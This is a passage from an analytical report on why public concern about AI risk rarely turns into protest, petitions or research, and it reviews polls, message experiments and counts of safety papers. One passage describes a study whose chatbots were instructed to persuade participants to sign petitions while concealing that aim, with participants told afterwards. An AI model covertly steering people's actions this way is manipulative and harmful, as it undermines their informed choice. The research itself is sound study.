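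Many voters also had no chance to reward the politicians who had spoken out. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Irreplaceable quotes Sanders and another senator, Chris Murphy, in support of its campaign, and neither was up for election in 2026.

Data centres are easier to vote on than advanced AI, which has no elected regulator in the United States. Data Center Watch says data centres influenced elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in 2025. Georgians vote directly for the commissioners who regulate electricity prices, so voters with high bills know whom to vote out.

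Transformer reported that Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose others. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. A worried voter with $50 to give could reasonably doubt that the donation would matter. The industry's spending has also become an argument for mass campaigning, since campaigners who can't match the money might be able to mobilise more people.

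### Concrete harms or extinction

Campaigners disagree about whether to build on the anger over bills, jobs and water or to keep the focus on extinction. The February march in London tried to combine the two approaches. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, while other speakers talked about corporate power and the harm AI was already doing. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all concluded that AI development should slow down.

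Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion and then Pull the Plug, told Transformer that people didn't have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious future ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab points to the climate movement, which includes lobbyists, local campaigners, activist shareholders and people who block roads. She thinks this mixture works because they all want to limit warming. She is unsure whether groups worried about AI could agree on a single goal, but suggests they meet regularly and look for one.

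Campaigners who favour a broad coalition also expect the largest protests to be about something other than existential risk. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* put the chance at about one in three that, within two years, some event would make millions of people angry enough to protest against AI. It identified mass job losses, or possibly government surveillance, as the likely trigger. If so, a group that talks only about extinction could have only a minor role in the biggest protests against AI.

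Critics doubt that people who oppose AI for other reasons would help the cause of AI safety. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argues that a popular movement would probably fall for misguided proposals and confuse the policy debate. He also thinks people would associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expects that passionate people who misunderstand the problem would overwhelm an alliance with broader anti-AI groups. He gives the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

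One of the February marchers felt this discomfort. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes the experience of a first-time protester who believes that everyone will die if AI companies build superintelligence, but who otherwise welcomes progress in AI. The marcher thought some of the coalition's concerns, such as job losses, deserved to be taken seriously, but thought the one about water was "dumb".

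People who care only about extinction may have felt even less at home in December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* gave surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and environmental damage as reasons to march, and did not mention extinction. Its form let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but anyone who came because AI might kill everyone would have had to tick "other".

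The coalition's main weakness is that companies could satisfy many of its members without making AI safer or addressing other members' fear of extinction. If a developer paid for its own power lines, recycled its cooling water and built behind a row of trees, a neighbour who had objected to the bills and the noise might drop her opposition. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data centre likewise fell sharply once the project came with conditions.

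This makes a shared demand more important than a shared motive. A nurse who wants to keep her job and a programmer who fears extinction can both support a pause in advanced AI. PauseAI US takes roughly this approach. Felix de Simone, its organising director, says it welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. He also thinks it is essential to keep the message bipartisan, so that AI does not become a partisan issue in the United States as climate change did.

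It isn't clear from the turnout figures whether a broader message draws more people. PauseAI's November rally, which demanded a moratorium on advanced AI, seems to have drawn more people than the broader march two weeks later. The October walkout had a very broad coalition and drew two dozen people in San Francisco. But the walkout fell on a working day, the counts are rough, and we don't know how many people would have come to any of the three events if the message had been different.

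A larger movement also gives its organisers less control over what people do in its name. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. The activist reportedly belonged to Stop AI, which condemned violence, as did PauseAI. PauseAI bars its members from any illegal activity, but it cannot enforce that rule on people who only share its fears. Rogers thinks that confrontational protest can draw attention to an issue and help more moderate groups, but that violence can discredit everyone involved.

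### Going straight to lawmakers

ControlAI also seeks support from legislators, which takes far fewer people than a march. More than 100 British lawmakers have backed its statement on AI risk. If they all sit in Parliament, they make up about 7% of the roughly 1,500 members of its two houses. To get the same share of British adults, ControlAI would need close to 4 million signatures.

A small professional staff can approach legislators one at a time without having to persuade thousands of strangers to give up a Saturday. This avoids much of the collective action problem, provided donors pay the staff.

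Lawmakers' support for a statement does not by itself change the law. In February, PauseAI complained that the British government had not even held a consultation on legislation, despite promising to make AI safety a priority. The government sounded more receptive in September, when the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, said it needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology.

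Gains made through insiders can also disappear quickly. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required companies to share information about their models. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and by late 2025 was preparing to weaken parts of it and delay others. Politicians can reverse such measures more easily when few voters would notice or object.

Miller looks to the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined pressure on Parliament with growing public support. He notes that slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and very costly to abolish, and that AI may be similarly costly to restrain. Rehman expects to have two years, far less time than the abolitionists took. They formed their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the trade in 1807, and slavery itself took about three more decades to end.

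## Experiments on what turns concern into action

The "mobilization gap" is Social Change Lab's name for the AI safety movement's failure to turn passive concern into active participation. The lab used the term in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund proposal that asked donors for about $53,000 to study the problem. The term describes the awareness-action gap from a campaigner's point of view and implies that better campaigning could close it.

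Polls measure opinion and crowd counts measure turnout, but they cover different people, so neither can show why a worried person stays at home. In an experiment, researchers can give similar people different messages, offer them all the same action, and count how many take it. Three studies published between November 2025 and April 2026 come closest to this, although in one of them participants only chose between messages.

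### The harms that made people willing to act

Social Change Lab published the results of its trial in March 2026. The lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms that AI might cause, then measured how willing they were to act. It preregistered the trial, committing to a plan of analysis before seeing the data. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, gives four of the scores on the lab's mobilisation index.

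| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job loss | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

In its funding proposal, the lab planned to split people into groups that read about different harms, then measure what each group intended to do and whether they did anything tangible, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The top score is exactly 100, so the lab probably rescaled its results to give the most mobilising harm that score. It can't also have set the least mobilising harm to zero, because extinction came last with 14. Zero may stand for people who read about no harm, or the index may average several measures on which extinction wasn't always last. Either way, a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

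An index like this can make small differences look large. Suppose 23% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 24% after reading about extinction and 30% after reading about environmental harms. If the lab set 23% to zero and 30% to 100, extinction would score 14 and environmental harms 100, though they differ by only six percentage points. The lab planned eight groups, which would mean about 430 people in each, and chance could produce a gap of nearly six points between two groups of that size. An index that combines several answers would be less noisy, so the order of the harms is probably more reliable than this example suggests, but the scores don't show how much better a campaign about the environment would do.

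Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was already happening and when they were concerned for others, especially those they felt responsible for. Environmental harms fit this description. Data centres already use water and electricity, their owners can be identified, and readers can picture the neighbours or grandchildren who will live with the results. Extinction is easier to fear than to be angry about, and most people probably think it is some way off. Job loss falls in between, because some people have already lost jobs to AI while others only expect to.

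The researchers controlled what people read but not how angry they felt. People who already like protesting may also anger easily, in which case making others angry would not turn them into protesters. Research on climate change also links anger to action more consistently than it links fear to action. Environmental harms had another advantage unrelated to emotion, because decades of green campaigning have taught people what they can do about them.

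If anger and nearness do cause people to act, extinction could rise from the bottom of the ranking. Readers who expect it within two years think of it as near. A campaigner could also present it as a gamble that particular companies are taking with other people's lives, which might make readers angrier than a description of how AI could escape control. News can also make people angrier. The lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the peak week of the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people had used to make fake nude images. The lab ran the trial months before the alarming headlines of September 2026, and extinction might have scored higher after them.

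The harm that worried people most apparently did not mobilise them most. *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), from the Contentious Politics of AI Network, reported that AI-enabled warfare, including weapons such as drones that operate without meaningful human oversight, caused the greatest concern in Social Change Lab's research. The network inferred that warfare was the harm most likely to prompt protest, but environmental harms came top of the index. Similarly, 60% of people in Seismic's five-country survey were concerned about AI disrupting relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, yet relationships scored 20 points below jobs in the British trial. Campaigners who choose a subject from polls of people's worries could therefore easily choose one that mobilises fewer people.

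By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. A quarter of British adults would be nearly 14 million people, about 70 times as many as have signed ControlAI's statement worldwide. The setting probably explains much of the difference, because the participants had just read about a harm, had already set aside the time, and had a petition in front of them. Some would no doubt have signed without reading anything. The result supports the idea that many people would do something easy about AI if somebody presented them with the opportunity, but that few look for one. It is weaker evidence about action on extinction risk, because the petition asked for regulation in general, and a person who signed after reading about water use may have been thinking only of water.

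*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also finds that real campaigns fit the ranking. It compares the 300 people at PauseAI's February march with the 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. Signing takes far less effort than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but opponents of data centres have also collected more signatures than campaigners against AI extinction risk.

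### Choosing between messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

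Each message appeared about three times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A message scored about zero if people picked it as best and as worst equally often, and above zero if they picked it as best more often. The technique addresses a common problem with ratings, that a generous person may give everything nine out of ten.

Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

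The scores don't measure whether any of the messages would make people act. Respondents picked a "worst" message for every "best", so some messages must score badly even if all 18 would lead to action. Ruth, the Ohio bookkeeper, might write to her senator after reading any of them, while her neighbour might ignore them all, and both could give identical answers. Nobody in the survey signed or wrote anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe the choice in two ways, as picking the most compelling message and as identifying the one most likely to make people act, but a message can be compelling without giving anyone a reason to act.

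Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A few better sentences might similarly raise the average for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than how a message presented it.

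An average also hides small groups who respond differently. If 5% of American adults, about 13 million people, found extinction the most compelling message and the other 95% found it the least compelling, it would come last by a wide margin. Yet 13 million is far more people than any AI campaign has mobilised. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in the AI safety community to act, and suggest that these people are unusual. A small movement could still grow a great deal by finding more people like them.

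The researchers all work for organisations that campaign or give advice. Two are at Seismic, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their work gives them a professional interest in finding that a movement needs different messages. They have less obvious reason to want messages about extinction in particular to do badly, since they take the risk seriously and hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that reduce it.

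Jobs came first in the American survey but scored only 58 in the British trial. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the American survey had no environmental theme. Environmental harms might have ranked above jobs there too. Jobs ranked well above extinction in both studies. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs made losing a job feel especially immediate to Americans.

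Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that worry about jobs would lead to protest. Participants cared deeply about losing work to AI, but they rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who finds a message about jobs compelling may therefore take a class instead of protesting. In terms of the norm activation model, she has accepted responsibility for her own position but not for the wider problem.

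### Three proposed reasons why extinction messages fail

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and have trouble engaging with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They took these explanations from earlier research and didn't test them in the survey, but some of its results are relevant to them.

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of their own mortality defend themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging to their existing beliefs. The evidence for the theory has weakened. Researchers at 21 laboratories repeated one of its best-known experiments in a replication project called Many Labs 4 and found little or no effect. The theory also fits the message test poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction, which remind people of death, did better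 than messages about inequality. The children's theme also did well, even though focus groups discussing children repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's death is easier to think about than one's own.

Exponential growth is easy to underestimate. A quantity that doubles every six months will be 1,024 times as large after five years. Somebody who watches it double once and expects the same increase every six months will predict that it will be only 11 times as large. Psychologists have found this error even among educated people who know about it. If AI does keep improving at such a rate, the error could well lead people to think that dangerous AI is further away than it is. But this explains why people doubt the danger, not why people who already think it is near don't act. The same error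 should make people complacent about losing their jobs to AI, yet jobs were the most successful theme.

The evidence better fits the idea about personal reference, which comes from memory research that found people remembered information better when they had related it to themselves. Most people have had a job, been a child or had a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Yet the messages about children also ranked second among people without children, and older people whose children had grown up responded to them strongly. In the British trial, concern for others helped to predict action. People seem to need a particular person to care about, who can be someone other than themselves.

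Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an obvious counterexample, the fear of nuclear war, which mobilised huge numbers of people in the early 1980s. They argue that this danger was not abstract, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities. This explanation seems plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any danger that mobilises people will have some precedent in somebody's life.

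*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* offers another explanation, that people want someone to rescue and a story in which everyone dies leaves no survivor to root for. A campaigner can answer this fairly easily by pointing out that extinction hasn't happened, so everyone the reader knows is still there to be saved.

Researchers could test all these ideas with different versions of a single message about extinction. Some would mention death, and others would mention only losing control. Some would give a date, explain how fast AI is improving or name someone the reader loves. If people avoided only the versions that mentioned death, campaigners could keep the subject and would need to change only a few words.

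### Changing minds and collecting signatures

The largest of the three studies, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), measured what people did as well as what they thought. It ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and 14,779 British adults took part in one or both. The researchers, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, used chatbots to persuade participants because they wanted to know how far AI could influence behaviour.

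The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions. Most participants then had a written conversation, averaging about seven minutes, with a chatbot such as GPT-4.1 or Claude. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered their name and email address, agreed to receive the campaign's emails and submitted the form.

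| Action | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation behind the petition | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Donating from their own bonus | +4.9 points of the bonus (8p) | |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | |

The effects were smaller when people gave up something of their own. Signing and redirecting money already going to charity cost them nothing, while donations came out of their pay. The comparison is rough because the table mixes different units, but the pattern fits the cost explanation. The increase in clicking was no longer statistically significant when a single petition, about child poverty, was excluded.

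Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed people's opinions most also produced the most signatures. For each of the 15 combinations of chatbot and conversation type in September, they calculated how much it had raised support for the petition and how much it had raised signing. The correlation between the two was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. In March, across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18.

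These figures describe types of conversation, so a person's opinion of a petition may still influence whether she signs it. They are also imprecise. With only eight strategies, the March result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Because both experiments found correlations near zero, a strong positive relationship is less likely, but a moderate one is still possible.

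The results for information are more convincing because several of them agree. In the September experiment, a chatbot that concentrated on facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for one with other instructions. Both raised signing by about the same amount. Where people said they had learned more, their opinions had also changed more, with correlations above 0.8 in both experiments, but they hadn't signed more.

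Of the eight strategies tested in March, giving people facts about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people make a concrete plan raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A combined approach, in which the chatbot could choose freely among the strategies, raised it the most, by 23.7 points. The other four strategies were stirring people's emotions, encouraging them to see themselves as people who act on their values, having them imagine regretting inaction, and showing them how individual actions add up to results.

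Information can still lead to action, since even the least effective strategy achieved about two-thirds as much as the best one. Each strategy had about 1,000 participants, so gaps of two or three points between strategies could easily be due to chance. Showing people that their actions matter increased signing, but no more than making a plan or a commitment did. The feeling of powerlessness behind the low-efficacy explanation at the beginning of the report therefore doesn't seem to have been a special obstacle to signing, though it could still be one to spending a Saturday at a rally.

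### Persuading the doubtful or asking the convinced

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who had. Supporters' limited room to become more supportive didn't fully explain this difference, according to a check the researchers ran. They relate the result to political scientists' distinction between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act.

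Awareness campaigns about AI mostly try to raise concern, and they can succeed at that. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risk. Every story increased readers' concern. But if the pattern in the petition study holds for AI, most of the people a campaign newly convinces won't act straight away, and a group that wants signatures this month would do better to ask people who are already worried.

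Awareness campaigns may still be necessary for later action. Today's supporters of any cause include people who once knew nothing about it, and the experiments recorded only what participants did within minutes of the conversation, so they would have missed anyone who acted months later. Many people's concern about AI is also shallow. They mention it only when a pollster does, and they may be less ready to act than the supporters in the experiments, who had said they agreed with a specific demand, such as scrapping a limit on child benefits. Being "somewhat concerned" about AI is a weaker position and doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy.

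None of the petitions was about the risk from AI. They covered nuclear weapons, banks and climate change, the voting system, the treatment of pigs, facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work, trees, child poverty, care for disabled children and economic inequality. Facial recognition uses AI, but people oppose it because of surveillance. The nuclear petition is the closest match, since it also concerned a remote catastrophe that could kill huge numbers of people. The September results were fairly consistent across the petitions, including that one, which is mildly encouraging for people who want to campaign on extinction. But the public has had 80 years to get used to the idea of nuclear war, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament is long established.

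The biggest practical difficulty is getting people into the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a seven-minute conversation cost roughly £1.40. At the March rate of about one additional signature for every five conversations, each additional signature cost around £7, excluding pay for the rest of the survey. Few people would talk to a persuasive chatbot about a petition without being paid. The researchers suggest that reaching people may limit this kind of campaign more than the choice of argument does. A campaign would also have to decide whether to let its chatbot hide its purpose. The chatbot in the experiments did so, and the researchers told participants the truth afterwards.

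### How often people do what they intend

Much of the evidence on mobilising people comes from asking them what they would do. In a research review, *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (2016), the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb concluded that people act on their intentions about half the time. Ten years earlier, they had combined the results of 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. An increase of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of only 0.36 in behaviour.

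Many of the studies behind these figures concerned personal habits such as exercise and diet. People who skip exercise one day can do it the next, but people who miss a march can't attend it later. Half is therefore probably too high an estimate for protests, and the small crowd at PauseAI's November rally, after tens of thousands of sign-ups, is consistent with this. Half may be too low for signing a petition on the spot, because people have little time to forget or change their minds.

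The ranking of harms in Social Change Lab's trial would be the same for action as for intention if people followed through at the same rate for every harm. But the rates could easily differ, because opponents of a local data centre usually have a meeting to attend, unlike most people worried about extinction.

Psychologists try to reduce the loss with "implementation intentions", which are plans in the form "if this happens, then I will do that". Ruth might decide that when she has cleared the table on Sunday, she will open her representative's website and write three sentences. This strategy raised signing by 21.2 points in the March experiment, even though participants could sign immediately and so had little need for a plan. It ought to help more with a letter or a rally, where people's intentions have days to lapse.

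### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics say that campaigns about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe but didn't reduce concern about present harms. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* adds that participants worried more about dangers such as job loss, bias and disinformation than about threats to humanity's future.

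People who hear about extinction don't seem to worry less about biased hiring software, which answers the objection as far as worry is concerned. This is good news for broad coalitions like the one behind the October walkout, because their members can talk about different dangers without undermining one another's messages.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, however, and action requires time and money, which are more limited. Someone can worry about ten dangers at once but have only one free Saturday this week and perhaps $50 to give. If a campaign about extinction persuades her to give both to the cause of a moratorium, she has neither left for the campaign against a data centre in her town, even if she still worries about the water supply. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to show people both causes, give each person money to divide between them or keep, and test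 whether a message about one reduces what they give to the other.

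## AI researchers who see the risk and work on something else

AI researchers face fewer obstacles to acting on AI risk than almost anyone else. Ruth, the bookkeeper, would need years of training to do technical work on it, while a machine learning researcher might only have to pick a different subject for her next paper. If awareness and ability were enough, a large part of the field would be working on safety.

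### What researchers believe

The best-known evidence is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents were asked to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then estimate how likely various long-run outcomes were. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. About 38% put the chance at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more.

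Still, 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. They were split on the pace of progress, with 35% wanting it slower than it was and 38% wanting it faster. They agreed more about AI safety research. Seven in ten wanted society to give it a higher priority, compared with 48% in an earlier survey described in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

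Grace's group ran another survey in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the results should be out soon. More recent estimates come from a panel that includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the panel's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow. These figures can't show whether AI researchers have become more worried since 2023, because both the panel and the question are different.

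A University College London survey seems to give a different picture of AI researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,718 written answers in June and July 2024 to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. More researchers mentioned hype, or the public's poor understanding of AI, than existential risk.

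The 3.4% slightly understates worry about unfriendly AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into about 50 categories, and counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Added to the 3.4%, these come to 12% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories. That would put them ahead of malicious use, but anyone who merges these categories should also merge malicious use with misuse, which would put human wrongdoing and carelessness back in first place with up to 20%.

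### Why the two questions give such different answers

One person could give both answers. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity some decades from now and is certain it is already spreading false news. She would be a typical respondent in the 2023 survey, and in the London survey she might well write "misinformation". The American public shows the same pattern. Most people call the risk concerning when a pollster raises it, but hardly anyone names technology as the country's most important problem.

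A 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who took her own estimate at face value would be unlikely to rank that risk below false news, unless she thought the deaths were very far off or that nothing could prevent them. So researchers may not believe their estimates firmly enough to bet on them or plan a career around them.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one random group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%, even though the second event is one way for the first to happen and so can't be more likely. Mentioning a cause evidently made the outcome easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also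 cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. An open question about a single worry understates concern about extinction, because it doesn't count researchers who rank extinction a close second.

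A researcher's biggest worry is probably a better guide to what she works on than her probability estimates are, since she can assign probabilities to a dozen dangers but has only one career. Her estimates are more relevant to what she would like somebody to work on, which is what the 70% were asked about. Even the biggest worry is an imperfect guide. About 7% of the London respondents were most worried about jobs, and it seems unlikely that many of them study the labour market.

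### How much of the research concerns safety

The newest count comes from a LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. A language model classified nearly 56,000 papers by their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
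| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

A separate count gave very similar results. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model on 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that the share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Both counts define safety roughly as people worried about unfriendly AI would. Silva's definition covers work on understanding very capable AI systems, keeping their aims in line with people's, and preventing them from escaping control, helping criminals or causing a catastrophe. Work on discrimination counts as ethics, and work on making ordinary models dependable counts as reliability. Silva objects to the field's use of this division because it treats racial harm as less important than catastrophe. The division also affects the size of the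 gap, because the 2023 survey defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and gave some respondents examples that included reducing bias. Some of the 70% may have wanted more of the work that these counts leave out.

The counts also err in the other direction. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, makes up 28% of the safety papers in the LessWrong count, and much of it would interest people who never think about extinction. The post does not score papers for their relevance to existential risk, and it leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

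The gap looks larger or smaller depending on who counts as worried. The next table divides several results from the 2023 survey by the share of papers that are about safety, on the assumption that opinions have not changed since.

| Researchers counted as worried | Share in 2023 | Multiple of the safety share in 2023 | Multiple in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want safety research prioritised more | 70% | 47 | 8 |
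| Give extremely bad outcomes at least 5% | 58% | 39 | 7 |
| Give them at least 10% | 38% | 25 | 5 |
| Give them at least 25% | 10% | 7 | 1.2 |

If only researchers who see a one-in-four chance of disaster should switch to safety, the gap between their share of the field and safety's share of papers has almost closed. The London measure showed no gap even in 2024, when 3.4% named existential risk and 4.2% of papers were about safety. Even with a 10% threshold, the gap is modest by 2026. If everyone above that threshold wrote one paper in five about safety and nobody else wrote any, safety would make up 7.6% of papers, slightly less than it does now.

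A count of papers doesn't show how many people work on safety, and the researchers who write safety papers may not be the ones who are worried. Full-time work on alignment was much rarer, at least in early 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) cites an estimate by *Time* magazine that 80 to 120 researchers worldwide worked on alignment full time. Grace and colleagues had found about 21,800 authors at their six venues. If one in ten of those saw at least a 25% chance of disaster, there were around 20 such people for every full-time alignment researcher.

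Safety research has since become a higher priority, as some respondents wanted. Its share of papers rose more than fivefold in three years. Those respondents may have had little to do with the increase, but the field as a whole can no longer fairly be called inactive on safety.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Struckman and Kupiec report that more than 50,000 people signed it within two months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark. No pause followed, and most of the researchers who signed continued in their field, which does not necessarily mean that they were insincere.

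Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people, including professors, engineers and chief executives. MIT was overrepresented, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Many did not agree with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One signatory had not read the whole letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it warned about, and talked instead about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the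 power of a few companies.

The letter's signatories wanted AI development to slow down and hoped that a public statement would get attention. Some were addressing developers. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but it could cite a thousand experts to justify the decision. Others were addressing governments. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Many also wanted the public to pay attention. James Koppel, among the few worried mainly about extinction, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

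In Darley and Latané's terms, signing was closer to reporting an emergency than to intervening in it. The signatories had noticed a problem and told the people they thought could deal with it. Signing did not commit them to anything more. Only a handful of companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a professor who signed and returned to her robotics research the next day broke no promise.

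The interviews also show that a signature is weak evidence of what the signer believed. Counting signatories would overstate how many researchers feared extinction in 2023 and how many of them were failing to act on that fear.

Two famous signatories of the letter took opposite courses afterwards. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has moved much of his work to safety. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) lists him as chair of the report, a review of the evidence, and as a member of LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his estimate, made in the year of the letter, of a 20% chance of catastrophe. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months of signing, though the same paper quotes him as calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence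 of human civilization". Great alarm about AI evidently doesn't determine what a person will do about it. Both men also had money, fame or both, and could start an organisation when they wanted to, which few of the other signatories could.

### Doubt, distance and unfamiliar ideas

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. He found that 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% agreed that AGI, which he defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least about a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI was too distant to worry about. These people probably accept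 the danger in principle but see no hurry, though in a survey about inaction they would look as if they saw the danger and ignored it.

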